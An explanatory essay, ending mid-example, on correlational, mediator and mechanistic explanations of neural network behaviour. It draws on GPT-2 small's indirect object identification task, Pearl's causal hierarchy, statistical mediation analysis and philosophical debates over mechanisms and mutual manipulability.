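# Mechanistic, correlational and mediator explanations of neural network behaviour

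## What would it take to explain why a neural network behaves as it does?

A neural network is a program that turns an input into an output through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. The numbers used in those steps come from training on examples. Because no programmer chose them, a network can do a task well without its builders knowing how. A behaviour is a measurable regularity in a network's outputs over a stated set of inputs, such as getting a certain kind of sentence right or refusing a certain kind of request. Researchers explain behaviours in three ways. A correlational explanation identifies something that correlates with the behaviour. A mediator explanation identifies an intermediate variable that passes the input's influence on to the output. A mechanistic explanation describes parts whose activities and organisation together produce the behaviour.

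Millière and Buckner (2024) point out in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II* that one could write out a language model as a single, complete function and still not have explained what it does in a particular context. An explanation has to select a few of the many variables and make claims about them that could turn out to be false.

### A small transformer and a simple task

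Most language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a score for every token that might come next. The standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) describes the layout. Each input token starts as a vector, a list of numbers that encodes the token and its position. The vectors then pass through a stack of 12 to 96 or more layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which move information between positions. At each position, a head takes a weighted sum of information from that position and earlier ones, giving more weight to tokens that are more relevant to the current position. Each layer also contains a feedforward network, which works on one position at a time. At the end, a matrix turns the last vector into the output scores, or logits, and a formula turns the logits into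 probabilities.

In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) named the running sum of vectors that passes between layers the residual stream. Every layer reads from this sum and adds its own result to it. The heads within a layer work independently, each adding its own term, so a researcher can remove or replace one head's contribution and leave the rest of that layer alone. Researchers call any part that they can measure and alter separately in this way a component. A component can be a neuron (a single number in a layer), a head, a whole layer or a direction in the space of activations, which are the numbers that a part computes on a given input.

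GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers with 12 heads in each. Researchers still use it because it is tiny by present standards and they can inspect all of it. One of its best-studied behaviours is indirect object identification (IOI), the test case in *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). The network receives an unfinished sentence, such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", and should continue it with "Mary". The usual measure is the logit difference, the score for the right name minus the score for the wrong one. Over 100,000 such sentences, the difference averaged 3.56, and the right name scored higher 99.3% of the time. For a single sentence, a difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John".

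A person could do the task in three steps: find the names, drop any name that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. If the network does something similar, repeating Mary's name as well should cause more errors. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence like "Mary had a good day", the network preferred "John" in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. When the inserted sentence mentioned John instead, the figure was 0.4%. Repetition therefore affects the answer, but the experiment changes only the input, so it doesn't show where in the network the repetition matters, or how.

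### Three answers to the question "why Mary?"

A researcher might begin by looking for activations that correlate with right and wrong answers. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, did this for GPT-2 small on 300 IOI sentences. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a layer's activations as a large set of features, only a few of them active at once. Of the 24,576 features, number 17,491 tracked failure most closely. It was about 56 times stronger on the sentences that GPT-2 small got wrong, and an automatic labelling tool had labelled it as concerning cryptographic keys. The feature was nearly inactive except in the 45 sentences where the object being given was "the keys". GPT-2 small failed on 93.3% of those sentences and 7.5% of the others.

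This suggests a neat story in which the network mixes up door keys with encryption keys and loses track of the names. Moghadasi and Ghaderi tested it by subtracting the feature's contribution from the residual stream in all 45 sentences. Accuracy went from 6.7% to 4.4%, which is to say from three right answers to two. The feature predicted failure very well, and removing it repaired nothing. (Their overall accuracy of 79.7% does not contradict the 99.3% above. They counted an answer as right only if the first word produced was the right name, so a continuation such as "the" fails their test even where "Mary" is far ahead of "John".)

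An experiment by Wang and colleagues on four attention heads gives a different sort of answer. They ran the network on an ordinary sentence, in which John does the giving, but replaced the output of those four heads with what the same heads compute when Mary does the giving. The average logit difference went from 3.55 to −3.16. The network now favoured "John" almost as strongly as it had favoured "Mary", although the input sentence had not changed. Information about which name occurs twice evidently reaches the answer through these heads, which makes them a mediator, a variable on a causal path between a cause and its effect. The experiment does not show how the heads get this information or what later components do with it.

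A mechanistic explanation would list the parts of the network involved, state what each one does, and show how their arrangement produces the output. Wang and colleagues proposed an explanation of this kind, involving 26 attention heads, for how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

### Causal graphs and interventions

The vocabulary for comparing such answers comes from causal inference, the study of how to draw conclusions about causes from data. The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed much of this vocabulary. A causal graph is a diagram whose points are variables and whose arrows run from causes to their direct effects. Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, stresses that leaving out an arrow is the strong assumption, because it rules out any direct influence, while including one allows for an influence of unknown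 size, perhaps none.

Behind the graph stand equations, one for each variable. For a chain in which Z affects X and X affects Y, they are

z = f_Z(u_Z)
x = f_X(z, u_X)
y = f_Y(x, u_Y)

where each u collects the outside factors that the graph leaves unexplained. An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value from outside, whatever its usual causes would have made it, and lets the rest run on. Pearl writes it do(X = x₀). In the equations, the middle line gives way to x = x₀ and the other two stay as they are. Hence two quantities that look alike can differ. P(Y | X = x₀) describes Y in the cases where X happened to equal x₀, and P(Y | do(X = x₀)) describes Y when somebody forces X to equal x₀.

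Three variables can hang together in several ways, and three of these arrangements matter for everything that follows.

- **Confounder.** A common cause, with arrows running from it to two other variables. The two will usually correlate even if neither affects the other.
- **Mediator.** A link in a chain, with an arrow coming in from the cause and an arrow going out to the effect. The four heads in the swapping experiment are an example.
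- **Collider.** A common effect, with arrows running into it from two causes. Independent causes become dependent once one looks only at cases with a given value of the collider. Pearl's example is a pair of coins. The tosses are independent, but for someone who knows that at least one coin landed tails, a head on the first guarantees a tail on the second.

Colliders can mislead a researcher who studies only a network's mistakes. Suppose a rare name and an awkward object each make failure more likely, but are unrelated across the full set of sentences. Among the failed sentences, those without a rare name will contain awkward objects more often than usual, so the two properties will look related.

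A spurious cause is a variable whose correlation with the effect vanishes under intervention. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with two dice, where X is the sum of the throws and Y the difference. If the sum is 2, both dice show a one, so the difference must be zero and P(Y = 0 | X = 2) = 1. If someone instead reports the sum as 2 whatever the dice show, the probability of a zero difference is the same as for any throw, so P(Y = 0 | do(X = 2)) = 1/6.

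Feature 17,491 seems to be another such case, with the word "keys" as the confounder. The word activates the feature and also leads to failure by some other route. The word itself is probably a real cause of failure, because a program picked the objects at random and nothing else about the sentences varied with that choice. When Moghadasi and Ghaderi generated the sentences again with five random seeds, the failure rate on "keys" sentences stayed between 75.0% and 93.3%, but feature 17,491 was the best correlate of failure in only one of the five runs.

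### Pearl's ladder

Pearl sorts questions about causes into three levels, or rungs. A short note, *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy*, pairs each with a human activity.

| Rung | Activity | A question about the IOI task |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Seeing | Over many sentences, does a strong activation in a certain head go along with a high score for the right name? |
| Intervention | Doing | If a researcher replaces that head's output in every sentence, how much does the average logit difference change? |
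| Counterfactual | Imagining | The network completed this one sentence with "Mary". Would it have done so if that head's output had been different? |

An invented medical example from Bareinboim and colleagues shows that the answers can differ completely. Some patients have a natural resistance to a disease. Resistant patients tend to have high blood pressure, and doctors give a certain drug mostly to patients with high blood pressure. The drug helps resistant patients and harms everyone else. On the first rung, the drug looks beneficial, because 74% of the people who took it survive, against 32% of those who did not. On the second rung, it is harmful overall, because 25% would survive if everybody took it and 40% if nobody did. A third-rung question is how many of the untreated patients who died would have lived had they taken the drug, and the answer is only about 2%.

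The move from the first rung to the second fails here because the people who took the drug were different to begin with. The move from the second to the third fails because an experiment on a population yields averages. Suppose half the patients in a trial survive with the treatment and half survive without it. The treatment might do nothing, or it might save half of the patients and kill the other half. The trial results would be the same, but a patient who took the treatment and died would have died anyway in the first case, whereas in the second the treatment caused the death.

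Bareinboim and colleagues proved that if one draws a causal model at random from any smooth distribution over such models, the probability that facts from a lower rung settle everything on a higher one is zero. Added assumptions can answer some higher-rung questions, but they have to come from outside the lower-rung data. Much of causal inference consists of working out which assumptions suffice for which question.

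Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply the ladder to research on language models, with refusal as their example. If activations at some layer predict whether a model will refuse a request, a researcher can conclude that refusal is decodable from that layer. This doesn't show that the layer computes refusal, because something in an earlier layer may affect both the activations and the refusal. If replacing the activations changes how often the model refuses, the researcher can conclude that intervening there changes refusal under the conditions tested. This doesn't show that the layer is *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect would hold for a new style of prompt.

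### What is unusual about networks

In medicine, counterfactual questions, the third rung, are mostly out of reach because nobody can go back and withhold a drug from a patient who has already taken it. With a neural network, a researcher can read and set any activation exactly, and so can run the network twice on the same sentence, changing only one chosen activation and whatever depends on it. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) treats the network's own computation as the full causal graph, which few sciences have to start with.

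Joshi and colleagues therefore take a slightly surprising position when they regard counterfactual claims about networks as largely unverifiable without controlled supervision, but the disagreement is probably smaller than it looks. A researcher can set a certain head's output to zero and run the network once more to see what it would have produced on this sentence. To find out what it would have produced if it had not detected that John's name occurs twice, the researcher must first know which activations represent that fact and what values they would otherwise have had, and inspecting the network does not directly reveal either.

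The hard part is choosing the variables. Mueller and colleagues observe that, by the usual definition, every component between input and output can count as a mediator, so it is much easier to find a mediator than to find one worth knowing about. Attention heads and single neurons are the obvious candidates, but a variable that matters may be spread over many neurons. GPT-2 small's residual stream holds 768 numbers at each position. These have more than 10²³⁰ possible subsets, and a variable could also be a direction that mixes the numbers in different proportions.

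An intervention also has to replace a component's output with some value, and the choice of value affects what the result means. Wang and colleagues found that setting heads' outputs to zero gave noisy results, perhaps because later parts of the network rely on a head's average output. They switched to averages taken over sentences with three unrelated names. These averages keep the information that a name is present but remove which name it is, so the experiment tests something narrower than deleting the head would.

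Controlling an intervention exactly does not remove the need to interpret its result either. Moghadasi and Ghaderi knew exactly what they had subtracted from the residual stream, but the result still had several possible explanations. The feature might be a by-product of a computation that had already gone wrong, it might be one of several features that jointly cause the failure, or the decisive step might lie in an earlier layer.

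## Why can correlations not tell an intermediate cause from a common cause?

An activation that correlates with both a network's input and its output might lie on the causal path between them, or it might be a by-product of something else that affects the output. Psychologists have faced the same ambiguity for decades, and they can't set a person's anxiety or self-confidence to a chosen value the way researchers can set an activation. Their usual method, mediation analysis, estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable, but it depends on causal assumptions that they often can't test with the data.

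### Mediation by regression

The best-known version of the method comes from Baron and Kenny (1986), in *The Moderator-Mediator Variable Distinction in Social Psychological Research*. One of their examples concerns crowding. People may do worse at a task in a crowded place because the crowd makes them feel less in control. Crowding is then the cause X, perceived control the suspected mediator M, and task performance the outcome Y. (A moderator, by contrast, changes the strength or direction of an effect. Sex can moderate the effect of a treatment without lying on any path from the treatment to the outcome.)

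The procedure fits three straight-line equations to the data:

M = aX + error
Y = cX + error
Y = c′X + bM + error

The coefficient c is the total effect of X. The adjusted coefficient c′ compares people who differ in X but have the same level of M, and it stands for the direct effect. Baron and Kenny accepted M as a mediator if X predicted M, X predicted Y, and M predicted Y with X held constant. The coefficient of X should then shrink from c to c′, and the mediation is complete if c′ is zero.

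Substituting the first equation into the third gives Y = (c′ + ab)X + error, so c = c′ + ab. The indirect effect is ab, or c − c′. Kenny (2025) notes that this equality is exact in ordinary regression if all the equations use the same people and the same additional variables. The direct and indirect effects can have opposite signs, so X may appear to have no effect on Y even though it affects Y by two routes.

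Baron and Kenny stated two assumptions, that researchers measure M without error and that Y does not cause M. They did not mention a third, that M and Y have no common cause. According to Kenny, their submitted manuscript discussed confounding, but the editor suggested cutting that part, and they agreed. The omission may have mattered, because the paper became the standard reference. Kenny cites a survey of 50 mediation studies published in 2002, of which seven mentioned confounding. More than half used data collected at a single time, which makes it hard to know whether the mediator came before the outcome.

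### The same correlations from a chain and a fork

MacKinnon, Krull and Lockwood showed in 2000 that mediation and confounding are statistically identical. In both cases, a researcher adds a third variable to a regression and measures how much the coefficient of X changes. If the third variable is a mediator, the change is the indirect effect of X. If it is a confounder, the change is bias, and the adjusted coefficient, c′, is the better estimate of X's effect. Because the calculation is the same, the researcher needs information from outside the regression to tell which it is.

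A small example makes this concrete. Take three standardised variables, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and call the third one Z because its role is in question. In both of the following models,

Y = 0.5Z + 0.2X + noise.

In the chain, X causes Z, with Z = 0.6X + noise. In the fork, Z causes X, with X = 0.6Z + noise. Both structures give the same correlations, which are 0.6 between X and Z, 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.5 between X and Y, and 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.62 between Z and Y.

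| | Chain (X causes Z) | Fork (Z causes X) |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of X and Z | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Correlation of X and Y | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Correlation of Z and Y | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Change in Y if someone raises X by one | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Change in Y if someone raises Z by one | 0.5 | 0.62 |

Regression on data from either model gives c = 0.5, c′ = 0.2 and ab = 0.3. In the chain, raising X by one raises Z by 0.6, which adds 0.3 to the direct effect of 0.2, so Y rises by 0.5. In the fork, raising X by one does not change Z, so Y rises by only 0.2. A researcher who mistook the fork for a chain would therefore predict a rise of 0.5, two and a half times the real effect.

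If the noise follows a normal distribution, the three correlations completely describe the joint distribution of these variables, so even an infinitely large sample would look the same under both models. Noise with other distributions can provide information about the direction of an arrow, but only with further assumptions about the form of the equations. Some researchers try to check their model by swapping the mediator and the outcome and rerunning the analysis, which Kenny lists among the practices to avoid.

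If Z comes after X, Z cannot be a common cause of X and Y, which rules out the fork. In a transformer, the order of the layers often settles such questions. But something earlier than both Z and Y could still cause both.

### A hidden common cause

Suppose now that researchers assign X by tossing a coin for each person. Nothing about the people can then influence X, so any correlation between X and Y reflects the total effect of X. The researchers still do not know how much of this effect is direct and how much is indirect, because they have not randomised the mediator.

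The same correlations can show this. Let U be an unmeasured variable, also standardised and unrelated to X, that affects both Z and Y:

Z = 0.6X + 0.64U + noise
Y = 0.5X + 0.5U + noise

Here Z has no effect on Y. X and Z again correlate at 0.6, X and Y at 0.5, and Z and Y at 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.64 × 0.5 = 0.62. Regression therefore again estimates a direct effect of 0.2 and an indirect effect of 0.3, although the true effects are 0.5 and zero.

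The error arises because Z is a collider, with arrows from both X and U. Among people with the same value of Z, those with a high X tend to have a low U, which lowers their Y. Holding Z constant therefore makes the effect of X look smaller than it is. In *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, Robins and Greenland (1992) showed that adjusting for an intermediate variable, the usual way to estimate a direct effect, can produce this kind of bias. They also showed that randomising the exposure alone cannot separate direct from indirect effects without special assumptions, even in a crossover trial, where each person receives both conditions in turn.

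### Direct and indirect effects without straight lines

The product ab is a sensible measure only if the relations are linear and the effect of M is the same at every level of X. Robins and Greenland, and later Pearl in 2001, used definitions that do not require these conditions. These definitions compare potential outcomes, which are the outcomes a person would have under different specified circumstances, including ones that never occurred.

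Imagine a drug that treats an illness and also improves sleep. Let X be 1 for a patient who takes it and 0 for one who does not. M(1) is how the patient would sleep with the drug and M(0) how the same patient would sleep without it. More generally, Y(x, M(x′)) is the outcome under treatment x when the mediator has the value it would have had under treatment x′. Averaged over patients, the effects are:

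- **Total effect:** Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)).
- **Natural direct effect (NDE):** Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0)). The patient gets the drug but sleeps as if without it.
- **Natural indirect effect (NIE):** Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0)). The patient takes the drug in both cases, and only the sleep changes.

The NDE and the NIE add up to the total effect, because the term Y(1, M(0)) cancels out.

The term "natural indirect effect" (NIE) has two meanings. Pearl used it for Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)), the gain from changing the mediator while the treatment stays absent. The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele uses it for the quantity in the list above. From here on, NIE has VanderWeele's meaning, and Pearl's quantity is called the pure indirect effect (PIE). *Multiple Mediators* (De Stavola, 2014) sets out the two corresponding ways to divide a total effect, which differ in whether the direct or the indirect part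 includes the interaction between treatment and mediator. The linear chain above has no interaction, so the NIE and the PIE are equal, at 0.3. In an example from Kenny, where the mediator has more influence at higher levels of the treatment, moving the treatment from 0 to 1 gives an NIE of 0.168 and a PIE of 0.12.

The controlled direct effect, Y(1, m) − Y(0, m), compares the two treatments with everyone's mediator fixed at the same value m. An experiment that sets both variables can measure it, but it has no indirect counterpart. When the treatment and the mediator interact, the controlled direct effect varies with m, and subtracting it from the total effect does not in general leave the effect that passes through the mediator.

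### Two incompatible conditions in one person

The difficult term, Y(1, M(0)), is the outcome for a patient who takes the drug but sleeps exactly as he or she would have slept that night without it. Naimi et al. (2014) call such quantities cross-world counterfactuals because they combine an outcome under one condition with a mediator value from another. The question behind the term is reasonable, since a manufacturer might want to know whether a version of the drug that did not affect sleep would still work.

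To estimate Y(1, M(0)) from data, researchers need assumptions. Kenny lists four that suffice, given that the researchers have measured the relevant background variables:

1. No unmeasured common cause of the treatment and the outcome.
2. No unmeasured common cause of the mediator and the outcome.
3. No unmeasured common cause of the treatment and the mediator.
4. No common cause of the mediator and the outcome that is itself an effect of the treatment.

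Randomising the treatment secures the first and the third. Under assumptions of this kind, Zhou and Wodtke (2025), in *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators*, give a formula which for one mediator reads

E[Y(1, M(0))] = Σᵥ Σₘ E[Y | v, X = 1, M = m] · P(m | v, X = 0) · P(v)

where E stands for an average, P for a probability and v for a person's background characteristics. One takes the average outcome of treated people at each level of the mediator, then weights those averages by how common each level is among untreated people of the same background.

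Zhou and Wodtke state a further assumption behind the weighting. Among people with the same background, what the treatment would do at a given level of the mediator must be unrelated to the mediator level each person would have had without the treatment. A trial can't check this, because it would have to observe the same person in both conditions at once.

Even randomising the mediator as well may not be enough. Suppose every patient who takes a drug sleeps well and recovers. Without the drug, half would still have slept well, but none would have recovered. In a second experiment, researchers give patients the drug but keep them awake, and half recover. These results don't determine how much of the drug's benefit comes from better sleep.

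The NIE depends on which half recovered. If the patients who can recover without sleep are exactly those who would have slept badly without the drug, their better sleep contributes nothing to their recovery. The other patients would have slept well anyway, so the NIE is zero. If instead the patients who would have slept badly are exactly those who need sleep to recover, half of all patients owe their recovery to the drug's effect on sleep, and the NIE is 0.5. Both cases fit every result of both experiments. The formula gives 0.25, which is correct only if needing sleep to recover is unrelated to sleeping badly without the drug.

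Researchers could learn more by recording how each patient sleeps without the drug, then giving the drug and imposing the recorded sleep. This works only if the first night has no lasting influence and nothing else about the patient has changed by the second night. These are large assumptions about people, but a neural network can be restored exactly to its earlier state, so researchers can compute the same effects directly inside one.

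The fourth condition on Kenny's list fails for a mediator when an earlier mediator affects both it and the outcome. Zhou and Wodtke reanalyse data on prenatal care and preterm birth, with smoking and pre-eclampsia (a pregnancy disorder involving high blood pressure) as possible mediators. Suppose that better care leads some women to smoke less, and that smoking affects both pre-eclampsia and preterm birth. To isolate the effect through pre-eclampsia, a researcher would need to know how much each woman would smoke with better care and how much she would smoke without it. The first amount affects the birth directly, and the second helps to determine the pre-eclampsia she would have had without better care. No data set contains both amounts, so measuring smoking doesn't solve the problem, although researchers can still estimate the combined effect through smoking and pre-eclampsia.

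### Experiments on the mediator

The obvious remedy for a hidden common cause is to manipulate the mediator. Bullock, Green and Ha (2010) agree in *Yes, but what's the mechanism?* that this is an improvement, but they describe three threats that remain.

A manipulation may affect more than the intended mediator. Suppose researchers suspect that a news story changes attitudes to immigration by making readers anxious. They might show people a frightening film to raise anxiety directly, but the film could also make them angry. If attitudes change, either emotion could be the cause.

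Most manipulations also work on only some of the participants. The film will not raise everyone's anxiety, so the experiment measures the effect of anxiety only in those whose anxiety the film changed. The news story may have made different people anxious, and anxiety may affect their attitudes differently.

The remaining threat is that the effects may differ between people. Suppose that for half the readers the story raises anxiety by one point, but anxiety does not affect their attitudes. For the other half, the story does not affect anxiety, but each point of anxiety would shift their attitudes by one point. The story changes nobody's attitude through anxiety. Yet the average effect of the story on anxiety is 0.5, and so is the average effect of anxiety on attitudes, so multiplying them gives an indirect effect of 0.25. Even perfect experiments on both links would give this wrong answer,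 because the average of a product need not equal the product of the averages.

Bullock, Green and Ha concluded that finding mediators takes a programme of experiments. In the later paper *The Failings of Conventional Mediation Analysis and a Design-Based Alternative* (2021), Bullock and Green proposed varying the treatment instead of the mediator. Researchers add or remove features of the treatment that should affect some mediators and not others, and see how the outcome changes. They could compare versions of the news story with and without its alarming passages. This avoids manipulating anxiety by some unrelated means, but researchers still have to argue that the passages affect anxiety and no other mediator.

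Researchers who have only observed the mediator can do a sensitivity analysis, which calculates how the result would change if an assumption were false by a given amount. In the example with correlations of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.62 and X randomised, a hidden variable with a coefficient of 0.4 on both Z and Y would make the true indirect effect 0.15, half the regression estimate. With the stronger hidden variable from the earlier example, the true indirect effect is zero. Researchers can use this analysis to calculate how strong a hidden cause would have to be to change the result, but they need knowledge of the subject to judge whether one that strong is likely. If random measurement error makes up a fifth of the variance in the measured mediator, a true indirect effect of 0.30 is estimated as about 0.22, and the estimated direct effect is too large by the same amount. Kenny points out that confounding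 and measurement error can partly cancel, so correcting for only one may make an estimate worse.

Researchers can instead estimate a different quantity, called an interventional effect. To define it, they imagine giving each patient a level of sleep drawn at random from untreated patients with a similar background, rather than the level that each treated patient would have had without the drug. This needs no cross-world assumption, and it works even when the treatment affects a common cause of the mediator and the outcome, such as smoking in the prenatal example, so long as researchers have measured that cause.

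The sleeping patients illustrate the drawback. Under random draws, half of the treated patients sleep well and all of them recover, while the other half sleep badly and half of them recover. Overall recovery falls from 100% to 75%, so the interventional indirect effect is 0.25 in both stories. This is the correct effect for such an intervention. But in the first story the drug's effect on sleep made no difference to any patient's recovery. The figure is above zero only because the random draw assigns bad sleep to some people who would have slept well without the drug and who need sleep to recover.

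## What does a mechanism explain that an intervening variable does not?

Suppose a trial shows that half of a drug's benefit comes from better sleep. Doctors could then predict that a version of the drug with no effect on sleep would be half as good. They still wouldn't know how the drug improves sleep, or how better sleep helps patients recover. Many biologists would say that the mechanism is missing, and philosophers known as the new mechanists have tried to work out exactly what biologists want when they ask for a mechanism.

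### Parts, activities and organisation

*Thinking about Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) defines a mechanism as entities and activities organised so that they regularly produce a change from a starting condition to an end condition. Much of the later debate starts from this definition. Entities are the parts, and activities are what the parts do, usually named by a specific verb such as "bind", "open" or "diffuse". On this view, the general word "cause" means little until someone replaces it with such a verb.

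One of their examples is a neuron (here a nerve cell, not a number in a network) that passes on a signal. When neurotransmitter, a chemical messenger, reaches one end of the cell, the cell releases neurotransmitter of its own at the other end. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, sets out the textbook explanation, which runs roughly as follows:

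1. Neurotransmitter molecules bind to receptors on the dendrites, the branches where the cell receives signals.
2. The receptors are also channels through the cell's membrane, and binding opens them. Sodium ions, which carry an electric charge, rush in and change the voltage across the membrane nearby.
3. The change in voltage opens other sodium channels, which let in more sodium, which opens channels further along. The change travels in this way to the far end of the cell, the axon terminal.
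4. There it opens calcium channels, and calcium enters.
5. Small sacs filled with neurotransmitter join up with the membrane and empty their contents outside.

A mechanism's organisation matters as much as its parts. The mechanism works only if the parts have the right locations and orientations, and their activities have the right order, speed and duration. A neuron's weight, by contrast, is the sum of the weights of its parts, regardless of how they are arranged.

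Machamer and colleagues also require continuity. In a diagram such as A → B → C, each arrow stands for an activity, and if nobody can name that activity, the explanation has a gap. "Exposure → release" is true of the neuron, but it omits what happens in the five steps. Later philosophers loosened the definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) gives a minimal version that does not require regularity, so a mechanism may work only once.

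### Models that fit and models whose parts match

A table of how much neurotransmitter the cell releases at each level of exposure could be perfectly accurate. Craver and David Kaplan call this kind of model phenomenal, because it describes a system's inputs and outputs without its internal causal structure. In their view, a model explains how a system works only if its variables correspond to parts, activities or organisational features of the system, and the dependencies between its variables correspond to causal relations between those parts. The model needs to include only some of the system's details.

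Hodgkin and Huxley's equations for the action potential, the pulse of voltage that travels along the cell, are a famous borderline case for step 3. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023), the original model gave a role to the opening and closing of channels but did not specify the molecular mechanisms involved. Craver considers it a mechanism sketch, a description with gaps still to fill. Other philosophers reply that leaving out detail can make an explanation better, or at least no worse.

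The same distinction applies to indirect object identification (IOI). A person might do this task by dropping the name that occurs twice and giving the other. That rule almost always predicts which name GPT-2 small will prefer, but without further evidence it describes only how the network could be doing the task. It would describe how the network actually does it if particular components carried out those steps.

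### What would have happened otherwise

James Woodward's interventionist theory gives a different account of what an explanation has to provide. On this theory, to explain something is to be able to say what would have happened if things had been different. Millière and Buckner summarise the underlying idea of causation: X is a direct cause of Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y, or the probability of Y, with all the other variables held fixed. If Z stands for those other variables, there must be some values for which

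P(Y | do(X = x), do(Z = z)) ≠ P(Y | do(X = x′), do(Z = z)).

We can use the five steps to answer many questions of this kind. For example, tetrodotoxin, the poison in pufferfish, blocks the sodium channels of step 3. The textbook explanation implies that a poisoned neuron will fail to carry the signal to its far end, as indeed happens. We could not predict this from the table of exposures and releases.

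Franklin-Hall describes a false explanation that shows why such questions matter. Suppose that whenever neurotransmitter binds to a receptor, the surrounding membrane vibrates slightly, and that nothing else in the cell depends on the vibration. The false explanation is that exposure to neurotransmitter leads to vibration, vibration leads to calcium entry, and calcium entry leads to neurotransmitter release. Each step always follows the one before. But vibration and calcium entry are both effects of the exposure, so damping the vibration would not change the neuron's release of neurotransmitter.

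The vibration is harder to exclude by appeal to activities than by interventionism, which at least provides a test. Some defenders of the activities approach hold that productive activities share no general feature that distinguishes them from other occurrences, and that scientists simply discover which ones there are. Franklin-Hall objects that these defenders can then reject the vibration story only by saying that competent scientists don't talk that way.

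Woodward has also applied the theory to mechanisms. He requires each part's behaviour to follow a rule that holds under interventions, and he requires that the rule for one part can be changed without changing the rules for the others. Few cells meet that requirement neatly, since a drug that alters one channel may well affect others. A neural network meets it almost by construction, because a researcher can overwrite one attention head's output while every other component keeps computing by the same rule.

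### Testing whether a part belongs

In 2007 Craver proposed a test, mutual manipulability, for whether a part of a system belongs to the mechanism behind a behaviour. The test combines bottom-up and top-down experiments. In a bottom-up experiment, a researcher alters the part, for example by blocking the sodium channels with tetrodotoxin, and checks whether the behaviour of the whole changes. In a top-down experiment, the researcher activates the whole system, for example by exposing the cell to neurotransmitter, and checks whether the part behaves differently, in this case by recording the current through those channels with an electrode.

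Each experiment can reveal errors that the other would miss. The vibrating membrane passes the top-down experiment, but altering it does not affect release. Destroying a part that merely keeps the cell alive may stop the release, but exposing the cell to neurotransmitter may leave that part unchanged.

Critics charged Craver with inconsistency because he borrowed Woodward's notion of an intervention, which belongs to a theory of causes, but held that the relation between a mechanism and its parts is not causal. Krickel summarises this charge in *Saving the Mutual Manipulability Account of Constitutive Relevance*. Harinen (2014), in *Mutual Manipulability and Causal Inbetweenness*, traces the difficulty to the top-down experiments. An experimenter cannot first switch on a neuron's signalling and then wait for it to affect the sodium channels, because the channels' opening is part of the signalling.

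In practice, experimenters apply neurotransmitter to the cell's input and don't intervene separately on "the whole". Craver, Glennan and Povich (2021) therefore revised the test in *Constitutive relevance & mutual manipulability revisited* and called the new version "matched interlevel experiments". They now hold that a part belongs to a mechanism if it lies causally between the mechanism's input and output. The top-down experiment tests whether the input affects the part, and the bottom-up experiment tests whether the part affects the output.

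These are the two links of a mediation chain. Evidence for each link separately can mislead. In the example of the news story and anxiety, both links existed on average but not in the same people. The experiments therefore need to concern the same activity of the same part in the same circumstances, which is difficult in living tissue and much easier in a network.

### Is a mechanism only a finer web of mediators?

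If belonging to a mechanism means lying between input and output, mechanisms no longer seem to differ from mediators, and *Rethinking interlevel experiments* (2026) argues that they do not. Experiments on the action potential that satisfy the revised test consistently establish causal mediation, and we can interpret them without also assuming that parts constitute a whole. On this view, mechanistic research is valuable because it skilfully investigates complicated causal structures at several scales.

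A sceptic can also use a regress to argue that a mechanism is a set of mediators that scientists have stopped asking questions about. Channel opening mediates between binding and sodium entry, a change in the protein's shape mediates between binding and channel opening, and movements of atoms mediate between binding and the change in shape. Machamer and colleagues accept that descriptions of mechanisms stop at whatever parts a field treats as unproblematic.

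Defenders of a separate notion reply that causes come before their effects, but sodium enters during the neuron's signalling, as a stage of it. Parts and wholes also change together, whereas a cause and its effect are distinct events. Baumgartner and Casini, in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, recall that the original test had two aims, to describe a non-causal kind of explanation and to separate the parts that belong from those that do not. The revised test gives up the first aim and is at best incomplete on the second, since a part that fails the test might still belong.

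Much of the disagreement goes away if we distinguish the release of neurotransmitter, which is the final event, from transmission, which is the whole process from exposure to release. Sodium entry precedes and causes the release, and it is also part of the transmission. The second description follows from the first without another experiment, because anything in the cell that carries influence from exposure to release is part of the transmission.

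Organisation is a better candidate for what a mechanism adds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that descriptions of mechanisms usually include spatial, temporal or geometrical information that a causal graph omits. Suppose the calcium channels sat far from the sacs of neurotransmitter. Calcium would no longer trigger release, and a correct graph would lack the arrow from calcium to release. A description of the distances would explain this difference, which the graph only records. But a researcher could add distance to the graph as another variable. Organisation therefore adds something to a list of mediators, though perhaps nothing to a sufficiently detailed causal model.

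### The same question inside a network

The sixth layer of GPT-2 small is a mediator because it runs before the network produces output scores and its activations affect those scores. It is also part of the computation that turns the sentence into scores, just as the entry of sodium is part of the transmission. The physical distances between a network's components, and their orientations, do not affect its calculations. Its organisation consists of which component reads from which and in what order, and a causal graph can represent all of this. If mechanisms reduce to causal structure anywhere, they should do so in neural networks.

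A list of mediators and their effect sizes doesn't show how the mediators are arranged. Suppose a network has an input X, two components A and B, and an output Y, each either 0 or 1.

- **In series:** A = X, B = A and Y = B.
- **Side by side:** A = X, B = X and Y = A × B.

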